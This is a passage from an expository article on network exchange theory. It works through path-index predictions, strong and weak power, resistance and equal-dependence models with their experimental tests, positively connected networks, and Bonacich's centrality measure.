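X scores 4, Y scores 3, and V and the Ws score 0. Both Ws approach Y, the weaker of their two strong partners, and not X. Y also approaches the Ws and not X. This leaves V and X as a pair, with 1 each, and W – Y – W as a line of three in which Y scores 2. X now looks weaker than Y, so both Ws turn to X, and Y has no partner. Recalculating the scores brings back the same pair and line of three, so the procedure repeats endlessly.

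Lovaglia and his co-authors, who included two of the three researchers who wrote the 1988 paper, traced the problem to the assumption that weak people choose carefully among strong partners. Somebody who stands to lose nearly everything to either X or Y has little reason to care which of them scores higher. They assumed instead that people approach weaker partners if they have any, then equal partners, and otherwise any stronger partner. The Ws then approach both X and Y, the network does not split, and X and Y are both predicted to be strong. A simulation by Markovsky had pointed to the same result.

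The older removal measure classifies this network correctly without any repair, whereas the 1988 procedure failed. The group can make two deals with everyone present and still two if V or a W leaves, but only one if X or Y leaves, so the measure ranks X and Y first. However, the removal measure fails in Sheldon's network, which the 1988 procedure classifies correctly.

Lovaglia and colleagues found many networks besides Friedkin's in which the procedure cycled, and the version they eventually trusted needed seven rules for breaking a network into parts. This suggests that path counts are an indirect way of finding out who can be left without a partner. In a small network, one can find out directly by listing the possible combinations of deals, as with the three arrangements in the 1983 network. Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, sorted positions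 this way into excludable (D and the Fs on the line of five) and not excludable (the Es).

### Why terms drift towards the extreme

Dijkstra (2007), in *The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs in Exchange Networks*, traces exclusion to people who have more possible partners than deals they can make. The number of permitted deals therefore matters as much as the links. If the hub of a three-spoke star can make one deal per round, two spokes get no deal. If it can make two, one spoke still gets no deal, and all three have to keep bidding because any of them could be next. If it can make three, the hub can deal with every spoke, so they stop competing and each can hold out for an even split.

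Exclusion alone does not make the terms extreme, however. *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory* (Emanuelson 2005) adopts Simpson and Willer's (1999) definition of strong-power networks, which must contain only two kinds of position. High-power positions must always find a partner. Low-power positions must be linked only to high-power positions, and at least one of them must be left out in every round.

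Each condition removes something that could stop the drift. Somebody in a low-power position always misses out, so somebody always has a reason to offer more. Low-power people have links only to high-power people, so they can't escape by dealing with each other. High-power people always find a partner, so asking too much never leaves them without a deal. The kind of bidding that weakened D in the 1983 network can then continue until low-power people have almost nothing left to concede.

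In a weak-power network, by contrast, positions differ in their chance of exclusion, but nobody can hold a lasting threat over a partner. According to Lovaglia and colleagues, using power in such a network temporarily changes it in a way that reduces this difference, so the advantage stays moderate.

The 1983 network narrowly misses the definition of a strong-power network because its 8-point link joins two low-power positions. A line of five without that link meets the definition, but the Es there have so far not taken nearly all the points. Borch and Girard cite earlier research in which the person in the middle of a line of three obtained about 23 of 24 points, but the Es on a line of five obtained only about 18. Borch and Girard call the line of five "semi-strong", whereas Lovaglia and colleagues classify it as strong. *Lines of Power in Exchange Networks* (2001), which studied six lines,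 four of them longer than any studied before, also describes these lines as mixing elements of strong and weak power.

The pace of the bidding could account for much of the gap. On a line of three, one of the two weak people misses out in every round, so each has to raise an offer within a few rounds. On a line of five, only one of three misses out, and an F who has just had a deal may see no need to offer more. If that is the explanation, more rounds should bring the line of five closer to the extreme, but they will change little if people stop at 18 points because they consider it the most they can decently ask.

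Strong-power networks are also rarer than the experiments suggest. *An Analysis of All Networks up to Size 9* (Van Assen, 2003) used two theories to classify 142,660 networks under the rule of one deal per person. Only 4 per cent were classified as strong-power networks, compared with 43 per cent of the networks that researchers had studied. These classifications are predictions, not observed results, but the two theories disagreed about only 301 networks.

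This is partly because strong power is easy to disrupt. According to *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010), strong power is more likely when some people have only one possible partner and when there are no triangles, in which two of a person's partners could also deal with each other. A triangle lets weak people make a deal without the strong one, and most networks drawn at random contain some triangles. Exclusion is also not the only source of power, since *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (2013) lists it as one of seven structural conditions.

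### How one completed deal changes the others' positions

The path index gives each position one score for the whole round. But in many experiments people close deals one after another and then become unavailable to others. The people still bargaining are left in a smaller network, where their power may be different.

On the line of five, if the E on the left closes a deal with the neighbouring F, the remaining three people form a line, D – E – F, in which D and F compete for a deal with E. If the E on the left closes a deal with D instead, the E and F on the right can deal only with each other, so that E's advantage disappears until the next round.

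Borch and Girard looked for these shifts in archived data from experiments on lines of four to seven people. Participants could see the whole network, including which deals others had completed, and could make one deal per round. Each deal required an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation. They could send as many offers as time allowed, and the experimenters paid them for their points. The table gives the average points, out of 24, that the non-excludable positions earned in the final ten rounds.

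| Line at the start of the round | First deal | Later deal in a shorter line | Later deal in an isolated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 14.1 | – | 12.5 |
| Five people | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Six people | 12.4 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Seven people | 16.4 | 18.3 | 13.1 |

An E on the line of five took 17.5 points in a first deal (17.3 according to Borch and Girard's text) but 13.9 when only one F was left to deal with, a statistically significant drop. The rise to 18.8 when a line of three remained is in the expected direction but too small to establish anything, and so are the changes on the line of seven. On the line of six, where the path index predicts no strong positions, the figures hardly change.

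The rise to 18.8 is also well short of the 23 points that the middle person gets when the whole network is a line of three. In that network, the weak people have many rounds in which to outbid each other. When a line of three forms partway through a round, they have only the rest of that round before the network returns to five people. This fits the idea that exclusion works more through repeated disappointment than through people immediately recognising a strong position.

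An important weakness of the comparison is that the experimenters did not control which deal came first, so rounds in which D closed a deal early may differ in other ways from the rest. For example, D may close early most often in groups whose Es ask for little, and those Es would also have taken less from an F. Some of the drop to 13.9 could therefore be due to the people involved rather than the change in the network.

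The order of deals also shows how D, the middle person, fares over whole rounds, which points per completed deal do not measure. In about 75 per cent of the 82 rounds recorded on the line of five, the first deal was between an E and an F. The remaining E then dealt with the remaining F about 58 per cent of the time and with D about 42 per cent. These figures imply that D was left without a deal in roughly 43 per cent of rounds, and each F in roughly 28 per cent.

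Combining these frequencies with the average terms gives a rough estimate of earnings:

| Position | Share of rounds with a deal | Estimated points per round |
|---|---|---|
| E | All | 17.5 |
| F (end) | 72% | 4.8 |
| D (middle) | 57% | 3.3 |

The estimate assumes that an E gets the same terms from D as from an F at each stage, and that every round ended with two deals. The frequencies and the average terms also come from different sets of rounds, so the decimals are not very reliable. The order of the positions is more reliable because it depends only on the terms being similar and on the large difference in how often D and the Fs made a deal.

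On this estimate, D, the most central person, earned the least of the five. D missed out on a deal more often than an F did, and also lacked the one chance weak people have to do well, which is to be left alone with an E. An F gets that chance when D closes a deal first, and can then hold out for about 10 points. D never does, because once either E has dealt with an F, D and the other F compete for the remaining E.

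## Networks with small advantages and rival predictions

The path index gives everybody on a line of four the same score, but the two people in the middle earn more than the two at the ends. In the experiments Emanuelson analysed, a middle person who divided 24 points with someone at an end got 13.58 on average. Such small differences are typical of weak-power networks. In *The seeds of weak power*, Markovsky, Skvoretz and colleagues (1993) extended the 1988 theory to cover these networks, and their experiments supported the predicted effects.

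Identifying the position with the advantage is almost enough to explain strong power, because the terms of exchange then move towards the extreme. An explanation of weak power must also show why and where the terms stop moving. Exchange theorists proposed at least ten such explanations between 1992 and 2008 and compared them in several contests.

### The chance of missing out

A round on a line of four people can finish in two ways. Either each middle person makes a deal with the neighbouring end person, so that everybody has a deal, or the two middle people deal with each other and both end people get nothing. A middle person who keeps negotiating never has to miss out, since a partner is always available.

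Lovaglia and colleagues (1996) show how to calculate how often that happens if people have no preference among their possible partners. An end can approach only one person. A middle person approaches the end half the time and the other middle person half the time, so the two middle people choose each other in 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of rounds. In all other rounds, at least one middle person approaches an end, who accepts, and the remaining two people can deal only with each other. An end therefore gets a deal with probability 0.75 and a middle person with probability 1.

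In some networks nobody's choices may match, in which case everybody chooses again. One example is the stem, which has a hub with three partners. Two of the partners can also deal with each other, while the third, the captive partner, has only the hub. One round of choices has four possible results:

- The hub chooses the captive partner (probability 1/3). The other two then deal with each other.
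- The hub and one of the linked partners choose each other (1/3). The captive partner and the other linked partner get nothing.
- The hub chooses a linked partner, but the linked partners choose each other (1/6). The hub then deals with the captive partner.
- Nobody's choices match (1/6).

Leaving out the last case, the captive partner misses out with probability 1/3 ÷ 5/6 = 0.4.

These probabilities describe the start of bargaining, when every deal looks equally good. Suppose that on the line of four the middle people have pushed the ends down to 9 points and are keeping 15. The middle people would average only 12 by dealing with each other, so they now prefer to deal with the ends. The ends then get a deal in nearly every round and have no reason to concede more. If they use this to bring the split back towards 12–12, the middle people again care little whom they deal with, and the ends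 start missing out again. On a line of three, the ends are always under pressure to concede more.

People in the end positions don't win back everything they lose. This may be because people concede more after being excluded than they raise their demands after a deal, as Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky (1997) found in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*. Someone in an end position who is occasionally excluded could therefore stay at a slight disadvantage.

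The chance of exclusion does not by itself separate weak power from strong power. The people at the ends of the line of five get a deal with probability 0.69, according to Lovaglia and colleagues, and the captive partner in the stem gets one with probability 0.6. Yet the Es on the line of five took about 17.5 of 24 points in first deals, whereas the hub of the stem averaged only 14.41 with its captive partner. The Es have the larger advantage because somebody on the line of five always misses out, whereas all four people in the stem can have a deal. Theorists in this tradition therefore check for strong power first, and use the chance of exclusion only if they find none.

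### Three ways to predict the terms

Elisa Bienenstock and Phillip Bonacich applied an idea from game theory, the core, to exchange networks in 1992. The core is the set of stable divisions, meaning those that no group of people could improve on by making different deals among themselves. If each deal is worth 1 and u(i) is what person i receives, a stable division must satisfy

u(i) + u(j) ≥ 1 for every linked pair i and j,

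and the shares must add up to the largest total the network can produce. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare applies this to one seller and two buyers. One buyer has to go without and would outbid a rival who was getting anything, so both must receive 0 and the seller receives 1.

That fits the line of three, where the middle person got about 23 of 24 points. On the line of four, however, everybody can have a deal, so the argument doesn't apply. Stability requires only that each middle person and the neighbouring end share 24 points, and that the two middle people have at least 24 between them. If the middle people do equally well, each can have anything from 12 to 24 points. The core explains why the ends can't both have an advantage over the middle, but it doesn't determine how large the middle's advantage will be.

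Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, argued that even the sharp prediction for the line of three depends on treating each round as a separate game. If the two ends took turns sitting out, the middle person would have only one possible partner in each round and couldn't play one off against the other. An end could then in principle get all 24 points in the rounds it took part in. Whitmeyer concluded that the network only partly determines power, which also depends on people's strategies. In the experiments, middle people got 23 points, which suggests that participants either didn't find this strategy or couldn't keep it up.

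Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed a more specific rule in 1992, based on Emerson's idea of dependence. Two partners should settle where each would lose the same amount if their deal fell through. Game theorists call a stable division with this property a balanced outcome. If two people divide V points and could get a and b elsewhere, the first person's share is

a + (V − a − b)/2.

Each partner gets the value of their outside option plus half of what the deal adds. The outside options depend on what other people in the network are getting, so one has to solve for all the deals together.

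On the line of four, let x be the fraction that a middle person gets from an end. If that deal fails, the middle person can turn to the other middle person, who is already getting x and won't accept less. That leaves 1 − x. The end has no other partner and would get 0. The middle person's share is therefore

x = (1 − x) + [1 − (1 − x) − 0]/2 = 1 − x/2.

If x is a middle position's share, then x = 1 − x/2, so x = 2/3, or 16 of 24 points. The outside option is then worth 8 points to a middle position and nothing to an end position, so each would lose 8 points if the deal failed.

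In the experiments, the middle person averaged 13.58 points, which is 1.58 above an even split, while equal dependence predicts 4 above. The gap may be partly because the end person doubts the middle person's threat. To carry it out, a middle person who is getting 16 points would have to accept 8 from the other middle person.

Timing also affects bargaining power, because once one middle person has closed a deal with an end, the other middle person has no alternative left. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt argued in 2008 that people who foresee this loss of power should agree to more equal terms from the start. Borch and Girard's results fit this argument, since middle people took less once only the last pair remained. The average of their first and last deals, 13.3 points, is close to Emanuelson's figure.

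Resistance models instead balance what people hope for against what they fear. A person's resistance to an offer is

(best hope − share) / (share − fallback),

and two people agree where their resistances are equal. Someone whose share is far below the best hope and only just above the fallback resists strongly.

The version that Emanuelson found most accurate derives both quantities from the chance of getting a deal. With 24 points at stake, the fallback is 12 times that chance, and the best hope is 12 points more than the fallback. A middle person on the line of four has a fallback of 12 and a best hope of 24, while an end has a fallback of 9 and a best hope of 21. At a split of 13.5 to 10.5 their resistances are

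middle: (24 − 13.5)/(13.5 − 12) = 7

end: (21 − 10.5)/(10.5 − 9) = 7.

The prediction of 13.5 is almost exactly what people did. Because the best hope is 12 points above the fallback for everybody, equal resistance here means that both people gain the same amount over their fallbacks. The calculation is therefore the same as for equal dependence, with different fallbacks:

12 + (24 − 12 − 9)/2 = 13.5.

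The two theories thus differ only in what people treat as their fallback. Under equal dependence, it is what they could get from someone else in that round, which is 8 points for a person in the middle and 0 for a person at the end. In the resistance model, it is half the points, reduced by the risk of missing out. This gives a person at the end a fallback of 9 points, even though they get nothing if their talks fail, so the resistance fallback is best read as a rough estimate of what someone in that position can normally expect.

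The resistance model therefore starts from an even split and adjusts it moderately, which suits weak power but not strong power. For the line of five, it predicts that an E will get about 13.9 points in a deal with an end, far below the 17.5 that the Es took in first deals.

In the stem, under equal dependence, the two partners linked to each other would split 12–12, so the hub could get 12 points by offering one of them the same 12. The captive partner has no alternative, so the hub should get 12 + (24 − 12)/2 = 18 points from that partner.

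| Deal | Stable divisions | Equal dependence | Resistance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four, middle person with an end | 12 to 24 | 16 | 13.5 | 13.58 |
| Stem, hub with the captive partner | 12 to 24 | 18 | 14.4 | 14.41 |

(The range for the line of four assumes that both middle people do equally well.)

Equal dependence correctly predicts who has the advantage in each deal, and that the advantage is larger in the stem. In both networks, people obtained about 40 per cent of the predicted advantage. With only two networks, the similarity could be a coincidence, but it would also occur if the theory described people's alternatives correctly and overestimated how forcefully people use them in bargaining. The students in the 1983 experiment also fell short of the theoretical limit.

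### A hub whose partners can deal with each other

Consider a hub with four partners, who are also linked to each other in two pairs. On a drawing, this looks like two triangles that meet at the hub. The hub ranks first on all of Freeman's measures by a wide margin:

| Position | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Each partner | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

Without the links between partners, this would be a star, and the hub could expect nearly all the points. The links let each partner make a deal without the hub. Five people can make only two deals, so one person still misses out in every round, but that person can now be the hub. The hub gets nothing if the partners in each pair deal with each other, but if the hub deals with one partner, the other member of that pair gets nothing.

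The method used for the stem shows how even the risks are. Suppose the hub approaches one of the partners.

- With probability 1/2, that partner also chooses the hub, and they have a deal.
- With probability 1/16, both pairs choose each other, and the hub misses out.
- With probability 1/4, exactly one pair reaches a deal. The hub and the other two people then form a triangle, in which each of them has a 1/3 chance of missing out.
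- With probability 3/16, nobody's choices match, and everybody chooses again.

The hub's chance of missing out is therefore (1/16 + 1/4 × 1/3) ÷ 13/16 = 7/39, or about 18 per cent. The partners share the remaining risk equally, so each misses out with probability 8/39, about 21 per cent. In the resistance model, these probabilities give the hub 12.15 of the 24 points in a deal with a partner, an advantage too small to notice in an experiment.

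The core is empty for this network, which means that no division of the points is stable. The members of each pair must have at least 24 points between them, or they would do better to deal with each other. Each pair therefore has exactly 24 of the 48 points that the network can produce, and the hub has 0. But a hub with nothing would accept any offer, so its partners would gain by dealing with it unless each already had 24 points, which the two members of a pair cannot both have.

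In practice one would expect partners to keep changing. If both pairs split evenly, the hub can offer somebody 13 points and keep 11. The person who loses a partner this way can then offer the hub 12. The hub can always break up a pair, but it cannot prevent the excluded person from competing for a new deal. (The path index scores the hub 2 and each partner 1, so a higher score is not enough to establish an advantage here.)

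Emanuelson's data include two smaller networks in which some of a hub's partners can also deal with each other. One is the stem, whose hub took 14.41 points from its captive partner. The other is the D-box, a square with one diagonal. The two people joined by the diagonal have three links each, and they took 12.80 points from the other two, who have two links each. They had this small advantage because the other two are not linked to each other and would get nothing if the better-connected pair made a deal.

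These results suggest that a hub's earnings depend mainly on whether any partner would be stranded without it. The stem's hub has one such partner in every round. In the D-box, people are stranded only when the two best-connected people choose each other. A hub with four paired partners can strand one member of a pair by dealing with the other, but the pairs can strand the hub almost as easily. The hub cannot be stranded this way in either smaller network, so the results support this reasoning but do not directly measure what the larger hub would earn.

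### Contests between the theories

John Skvoretz and David Willer made the first comparison in 1993, testing four theories on eight networks. Three were the core, equal dependence and Noah Friedkin's expected value theory, in which the chance of a deal depends on how much similar deals have yielded. The fourth, which they judged the best, was their own theory, based on resistance.

Lovaglia, Skvoretz, Willer and Markovsky tested the same theories again in 1995 and added new ones. These included two versions of the resistance model. The first used fallbacks based on the chance of a deal, and the second also multiplied each person's fallback by their share of the two partners' combined links. On the line of four, a middle person has two links and an end has one, so the fallbacks become 12 × 2/3 = 8 for the middle person and 9 × 1/3 = 3 for the end. The second version therefore predicts that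 the middle person will get 14.5 points.

One version counted links because people may not be able to work out what their position is worth, but can easily see how many partners they have. That version won the 1995 contest. If it were right, the number of partners, which is a measure of centrality, would give people an advantage beyond its effect on their chance of getting a deal.

Emanuelson tested this in 2005 on eight weak-power networks, five of which nobody had published data on. Paid student volunteers sat in separate rooms and could see the network and everyone's payoffs on their screens. They bargained over 24 points per deal and, in all but one network, could make one deal per round. They changed positions after four rounds, or after ten in one network. Emanuelson ignored the first round in each position, or the first four in the ten-round network.

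Three of the networks, each with six people, contained two positions that never had to go without an exchange but had different numbers of links. The table shows the difference in points between the position with more links and the one with fewer.

| Network | Observed difference | Predicted, counting links | Predicted, not counting links |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5Stem | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Borg6 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
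| BoxStem | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Only the difference in the L5Stem was statistically significant, so Emanuelson concluded that links did not matter in themselves. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger than the significance tests suggest. The plain resistance model also predicts a difference in the L5Stem and the Borg6, because the partners of the better-connected people there are more likely to miss out on an exchange. Of the three networks, the two models clearly disagree only about the BoxStem, where the better-connected position had almost no advantage.

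Emanuelson also tested whether links mattered only at the beginning, before people had learned what their positions were worth. She compared the higher of the first two periods with the lower of the last two, which makes a decline easier to find. None of the eight networks showed a significant decline, but with only five to eleven groups per network, the test could have missed a decline of about a point.

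Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, the largest such comparison. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the plain resistance model ranked first and equal dependence ninth. The ranking measures precision, so a low rank would be expected for equal dependence, which predicts 16 and 18 points where people get about 13.6 and 14.4. The rank does not mean that the theory is wrong about which position earns more. Much of the data was the same as in Emanuelson's study, so the 2008 result supports the resistance model less than a comparison on new data would have.

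### How much the winners' authors matter

Several winning models came from the group that ran the test. Skvoretz and Willer's own theory won in 1993, and a model that Lovaglia and his colleagues had just introduced won in 1995. Willer also helped develop the model that won in 2008, and he and Emanuelson had proposed another model in that contest. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* cites the contests of 1995, 2005 and 2008 as strong support for Elementary Theory, from which this group's work developed.

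In 1996, Kazuo Yamaguchi used published data to argue that his model performed at least as well as its main rivals. Members of Willer's group sharply criticised his method. Whitmeyer objected that Yamaguchi's model assumes many interchangeable people in each position, whereas an experimental network has just one.

This need not be dishonest. People who know the existing results can choose a formula that fits them, which gives the formula an advantage in any test on the same networks. They also choose the procedure. In Emanuelson's data, participants held each position for only a few rounds and knew, or could soon see, that they would change places. Both features might keep the terms moderate, which helps a model that starts from an even split. Borch and Girard's figures for the line of four are some evidence against this, since they come from the final ten rounds of bargaining and are no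 closer to 16.

A better check is to compare the models on networks that were not used to choose them, and Emanuelson's five previously unpublished networks make this possible. The table gives the average distance between prediction and result across the deals she reports, with each deal counted equally. The baseline is a prediction of 12–12 in every deal.

| Prediction | Error in all eight networks (points) | Error in the five new networks (points) |
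|---|---|---|
| Resistance, chance of a deal only | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Resistance, also counting links | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Resistance, with the chance squared | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Even split everywhere | 1.60 | 1.32 |

(Emanuelson's own scores, which give more weight to deals that should happen more often, are 0.49, 1.11 and 1.19 for the three models.)

In 1999, Lovaglia and Willer proposed the version with the chance squared because the plain model had seemed to predict too little for people in strong positions. Both modifications improved the fit to the earlier results, but they seem to have been fitted too closely to a few cases, since on the new networks they did only slightly better than a prediction of even splits.

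The plain model does not have this problem, since its error was no larger on the new networks than on the old ones. It also has some support from outside the group. Peter Burke, who had a rival theory, compared eight models in 1997 and found an average error of 1.6 points for the plain version and 2.1 for the version with links. Emanuelson rejected two models that members of her own group had proposed and favoured.

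The plain model made its largest error, about 2 points, in one of the older networks, where two central people could each make two deals. It predicted 13.3 points for them, and they got 15.29. Emanuelson points out that if the two deal with each other first, their link drops out and each becomes the hub of a separate strong-power network. The chance of exclusion calculated at the start of the round can therefore understate how much they can demand later.

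## Experiments in which one deal requires or permits another

In nearly all the experiments so far, a deal with one partner ruled out a deal with another. Neuhofer and colleagues point out that most experiments and theories concern such networks. The middle person in the 1983 network lost because both neighbours could do equally well elsewhere. They could do so only because the links were worth the same and one deal could substitute for another. If the neighbours need something that only the middle person can pass on, a deal with somebody else cannot replace a deal with the middle person.

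### When resources pass through the centre

Suppose the line F – E – D – E – F consists of tailors. The E and F on the left have only cloth, the E and F on the right have only buttons, and a coat needs both. Each E can get the missing material only through D, so it loses the option that made D weak, which was to trade with F instead.

D's two links are now positively connected, since D has to obtain cloth on one side to deliver it to the other. But D isn't necessarily strong, because the E on the left is D's only source of cloth and the E on the right is D's only source of buttons, so D needs both of them as much as they need D.

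Toshio Yamagishi, Mary Gillmore and Karen Cook extended the 1983 work to networks with positive connections and networks that mix positive and negative ones in *Network Connections and the Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1988). They attributed power in positively connected networks to the local scarcity of resources. In their account, a central person gains power when few others can supply what that person supplies and that person's own suppliers are easy to replace.

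A small example shows how much depends on the suppliers. D can make one coat, worth 24 points, from one supply of cloth and one of buttons, and only D is linked to the suppliers. Assume that people care only about points, and that those whom nobody can replace share equally. (The numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.)

| Cloth suppliers | Button suppliers | D | Cloth suppliers together | Button suppliers together |
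|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

D is the hub of a star in all three rows. In the first row, the coat can't be made if any of the three people leaves, so D has no bargaining advantage over the others. Adding a second cloth supplier lets D make the two cloth suppliers compete, but the only button supplier can still prevent the coat from being made and loses nothing from that competition. D takes all the points only when both materials have a second supplier.

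The last two rows describe mixed networks. D's links to the two cloth suppliers are negatively connected, because D needs only one of them, while a cloth link and a button link are positively connected. The removal measure from the 1983 paper gives the same result, since the group loses no points if one of two cloth suppliers is removed but loses all 24 if D or a sole supplier is removed.

Kazuo Yamaguchi's 1996 model, as Whitmeyer describes it, places negative and positive connections on a single scale, the elasticity of substitution, which economists use to measure how easily one thing can replace another. Alternative partners are substitutes where connections are negative and complements where they are positive. The elasticity is infinite when either partner will do equally well, as in experiments that allow one deal per round and make every deal worth the same number of points. Lower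 values can describe intermediate situations, such as a buyer who could manage with one supplier but would prefer two.

Yamaguchi warned, however, that his method might not apply to positive networks in which people transfer material resources. In these networks the centre passes resources on, so it is least certain that his model applies where one would most expect a central position to help.

### When the centre needs every partner

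In the first row of the coat example, D needs two partners and has no spare. Patton and Willer called this kind of dependence inclusion. In *Connection and power in centralized exchange networks*, they predicted that it would weaken the centre and reported experiments that supported the prediction.

Emanuelson's later overview, *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, explains the prediction with the example of a director who can't make a film without hiring all three actors. The director settles with the first actor on even terms, because neither has anything to lose except that deal. If talks with the second actor fail, the director also loses the gain from the first deal, while the second actor loses only the second deal. By the third deal, the director has two earlier gains at risk.

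The resistance equation from the contests between theories turns this into numbers. Let each deal be worth 24 points, let x be the director's share, and let L be what the director would lose from earlier deals if the present talks failed. The director's fallback is then −L and the actor's is 0. Taking 24 as the best hope for both, their resistances are equal when

(24 − x) / (x + L) = x / (24 − x),

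which gives x = 576 / (48 + L).

| Deal | Earlier gains at risk | Director's share | Actor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 12.0 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Third | 21.6 | 8.3 | 15.7 |

The director ends with about 30 of the 72 points, instead of the 36 that three separate even splits would bring, and the last actor to sign has an advantage.

This calculation assumes that the director doesn't look ahead. In the first deal, the director accepts an even split as though the other two deals were certain, and then finds that they aren't. Somebody who foresaw the later concessions would demand more from the first actor. If everybody looks ahead, the order stops mattering, because all four people are in the same position: the director earns nothing unless all of them agree. An even division of the 72 points gives each of them 18. (Working back from the last deal, and letting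 the two people in each deal gain equally from it, leads to the same figure.)

The director then gets 6 points in each deal and the actor gets 18, but the director's total for the round is also 18, the same as everybody else's. The centre therefore looks very weak in power use per deal but average in earnings per round. By either measure, being linked to everyone gives the director no advantage over people who have one link each.

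An experiment could distinguish the two calculations. If people don't look ahead, the last partner should get clearly better terms than the first. If they do, all the partners should do about equally well, and the first should already get more than half.

A fixed sequence can shift the advantage to the first partner. Emanuelson's overview calls this "ordering" and a partner who has to come first a "gatekeeper". For example, patients who want a prescription drug have to pay a doctor before they can buy it from a pharmacy. The patient risks future benefit in the first deal, whereas the director risks past gains. Suppose that two later deals would bring the centre 12 points each, but only if it has first dealt with the gatekeeper. The centre then has 24 points at risk in the first deal, and the same equation gives it 8 points and the gatekeeper 16. A gatekeeper can get the best terms in the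 network even if it has only one link and no betweenness.

Corra's *Inclusion and ordering* tested positions that must complete several deals in a set order. The theory predicts that the two requirements together create a larger disadvantage than either alone, and the experiment suggested an effect even stronger than predicted. A plausible reason the effects add up is that a position whose negotiation fails partway through the sequence loses both the gains it has already made and those still to come.

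The evidence on inclusion comes from a small group of connected researchers. Emanuelson's overview also cites cross-national experiments that Willer published with Jacek Szmatka in 1993 as support for the wider theory. Willer helped develop that theory, and Corra has published with him. The direction of the effect is easy to believe because it follows from ordinary reasoning about holdouts, but its exact size calls for the same caution as the predictions in the comparisons between competing models.

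### When the centre can deal with everyone

Some hubs neither need all their partners nor have to turn any away. The overview classifies such cases with three numbers for each position: how many partners it has, how many deals it can benefit from, and how many it needs before it benefits at all. For a hub with three partners who have no links to each other, the theory predicts these terms:

| Deals the hub can benefit from | Deals the hub needs | Predicted terms |
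|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The hub takes nearly everything |
| 3 | 1 | Even splits |
| 3 | 3 | The hub gets less than half after the first deal |
| 3 | 2 | Even splits |
| 2 | 2 | The hub takes nearly everything |

In the second row, the links are independent, so nobody gets better terms than anybody else. The hub earns 36 points in a round while each partner earns 12, but only because the hub makes three times as many deals. Each partner keeps as much as it would in an isolated pair. A researcher who measured success by total earnings would find that the hub did three times as well as the others, and might mistake that for power.

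The third and fifth rows show how much difference one spare partner makes. A director who needs three actors and knows only three has to make concessions to them. A director who needs two actors and knows three can take nearly everything, even though the film still can't go ahead until both roles are filled. After hiring one actor, the director can choose between two for the last role, so neither can demand more on the grounds of being the only one left.

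The prediction in the fourth row is the least convincing. The director would like three actors but can manage with two, and the theory predicts even splits because no single refusal stops the film. But if the first actor refuses, the director needs both of the others and has less bargaining power with them. The director therefore loses more than one deal from the refusal, so one would expect the director to get slightly less than an even split. The difference may be too small to notice in an experiment.

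The work on scarce resources and the work on inclusion both imply that a central person does well if the partners need the centre and the centre can replace the partners. Their conclusions about the centre seem opposed only if one looks just at the network diagram. Yamagishi and his colleagues' account allows for a central person whose suppliers compete with one another, whereas Patton and Willer's inclusion concerns a central person who has no spare partner. For example, a concert promoter is weak against the owner of the only available hall but would be strong if three halls were available.

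Who has the advantage therefore depends not only on whether the connection is positive, but also on how many of its partners the centre can do without and whether they have another source for what it provides.

### A measure in which strong partners can help or harm

Bonacich tried to cover both positive and negative connections with a single measure. In his formula, well-connected partners raise a person's score when β is positive and lower it when β is negative.

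On the line F – E – D – E – F, the two Es have the same score and so do the two Fs, which leaves three equations:

c(D) = 2[α + βc(E)]

c(E) = [α + βc(D)] + [α + βc(F)]

c(F) = α + βc(E)

D's score has a contribution from each E, an E's score has one from D and one from an F, and an F's score has one from its only partner. With α set to 1, the solution is

c(D) = (2 + 4β) / (1 − 3β²)

c(E) = (2 + 3β) / (1 − 3β²)

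c(F) = (1 + 2β) / (1 − 3β²).

| β | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 4.38 | 3.97 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.55 | −2.16 | 3.78 | −1.08 |

The values for −0.5 are easy to check. Each E has a score of 2, so it contributes 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 to each partner, which gives D and the Fs scores of 0. They therefore each contribute 1 point to any E they are connected to, and each E has two such partners, for a total of 2.

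Subtracting E's score from D's gives β / (1 − 3β²). The denominator is positive for every value of β that Bonacich allows, so on this line D ranks above E when β is positive and below E when β is negative.

For a network of any shape, Bonacich writes the scores as

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1,

where R is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked people and a 0 for each other pair, I is the identity matrix, and the last 1 stands for a column of ones. The same scores are the sum of a series:

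c = α(R1 + βR²1 + β²R³1 + …)

The first term counts a person's links, the second counts two-step routes, the third three-step routes, and so on. When β is negative, the terms alternate in sign, so routes with an odd number of steps raise a score and routes with an even number lower it. The path index of the 1988 theory follows the same pattern, but Bonacich's routes may revisit people, and longer routes count for less.

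D has 2 routes of one step, 4 of two steps, 6 of three and 12 of four. At β = −0.5 these contribute 2 − 2 + 1.5 − 1.5, and the later terms also cancel in pairs, so D's total is 0. An E has 2, 3, 6 and 9 routes, which contribute 2 − 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.125, and all the terms after the first cancel in pairs, so its total is 2. D and E have the same number of links. Their totals differ because D has more routes of two steps, which lead to people who compete with D for its partners.

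The series also converges only if β is close enough to zero. On this line, the number of routes triples with every two extra steps, so the terms shrink only if 3β² is less than 1, which keeps β between about −0.577 and +0.577. In general, the absolute value of β must be less than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of R. That eigenvalue measures how fast the number of routes grows with each extra step.

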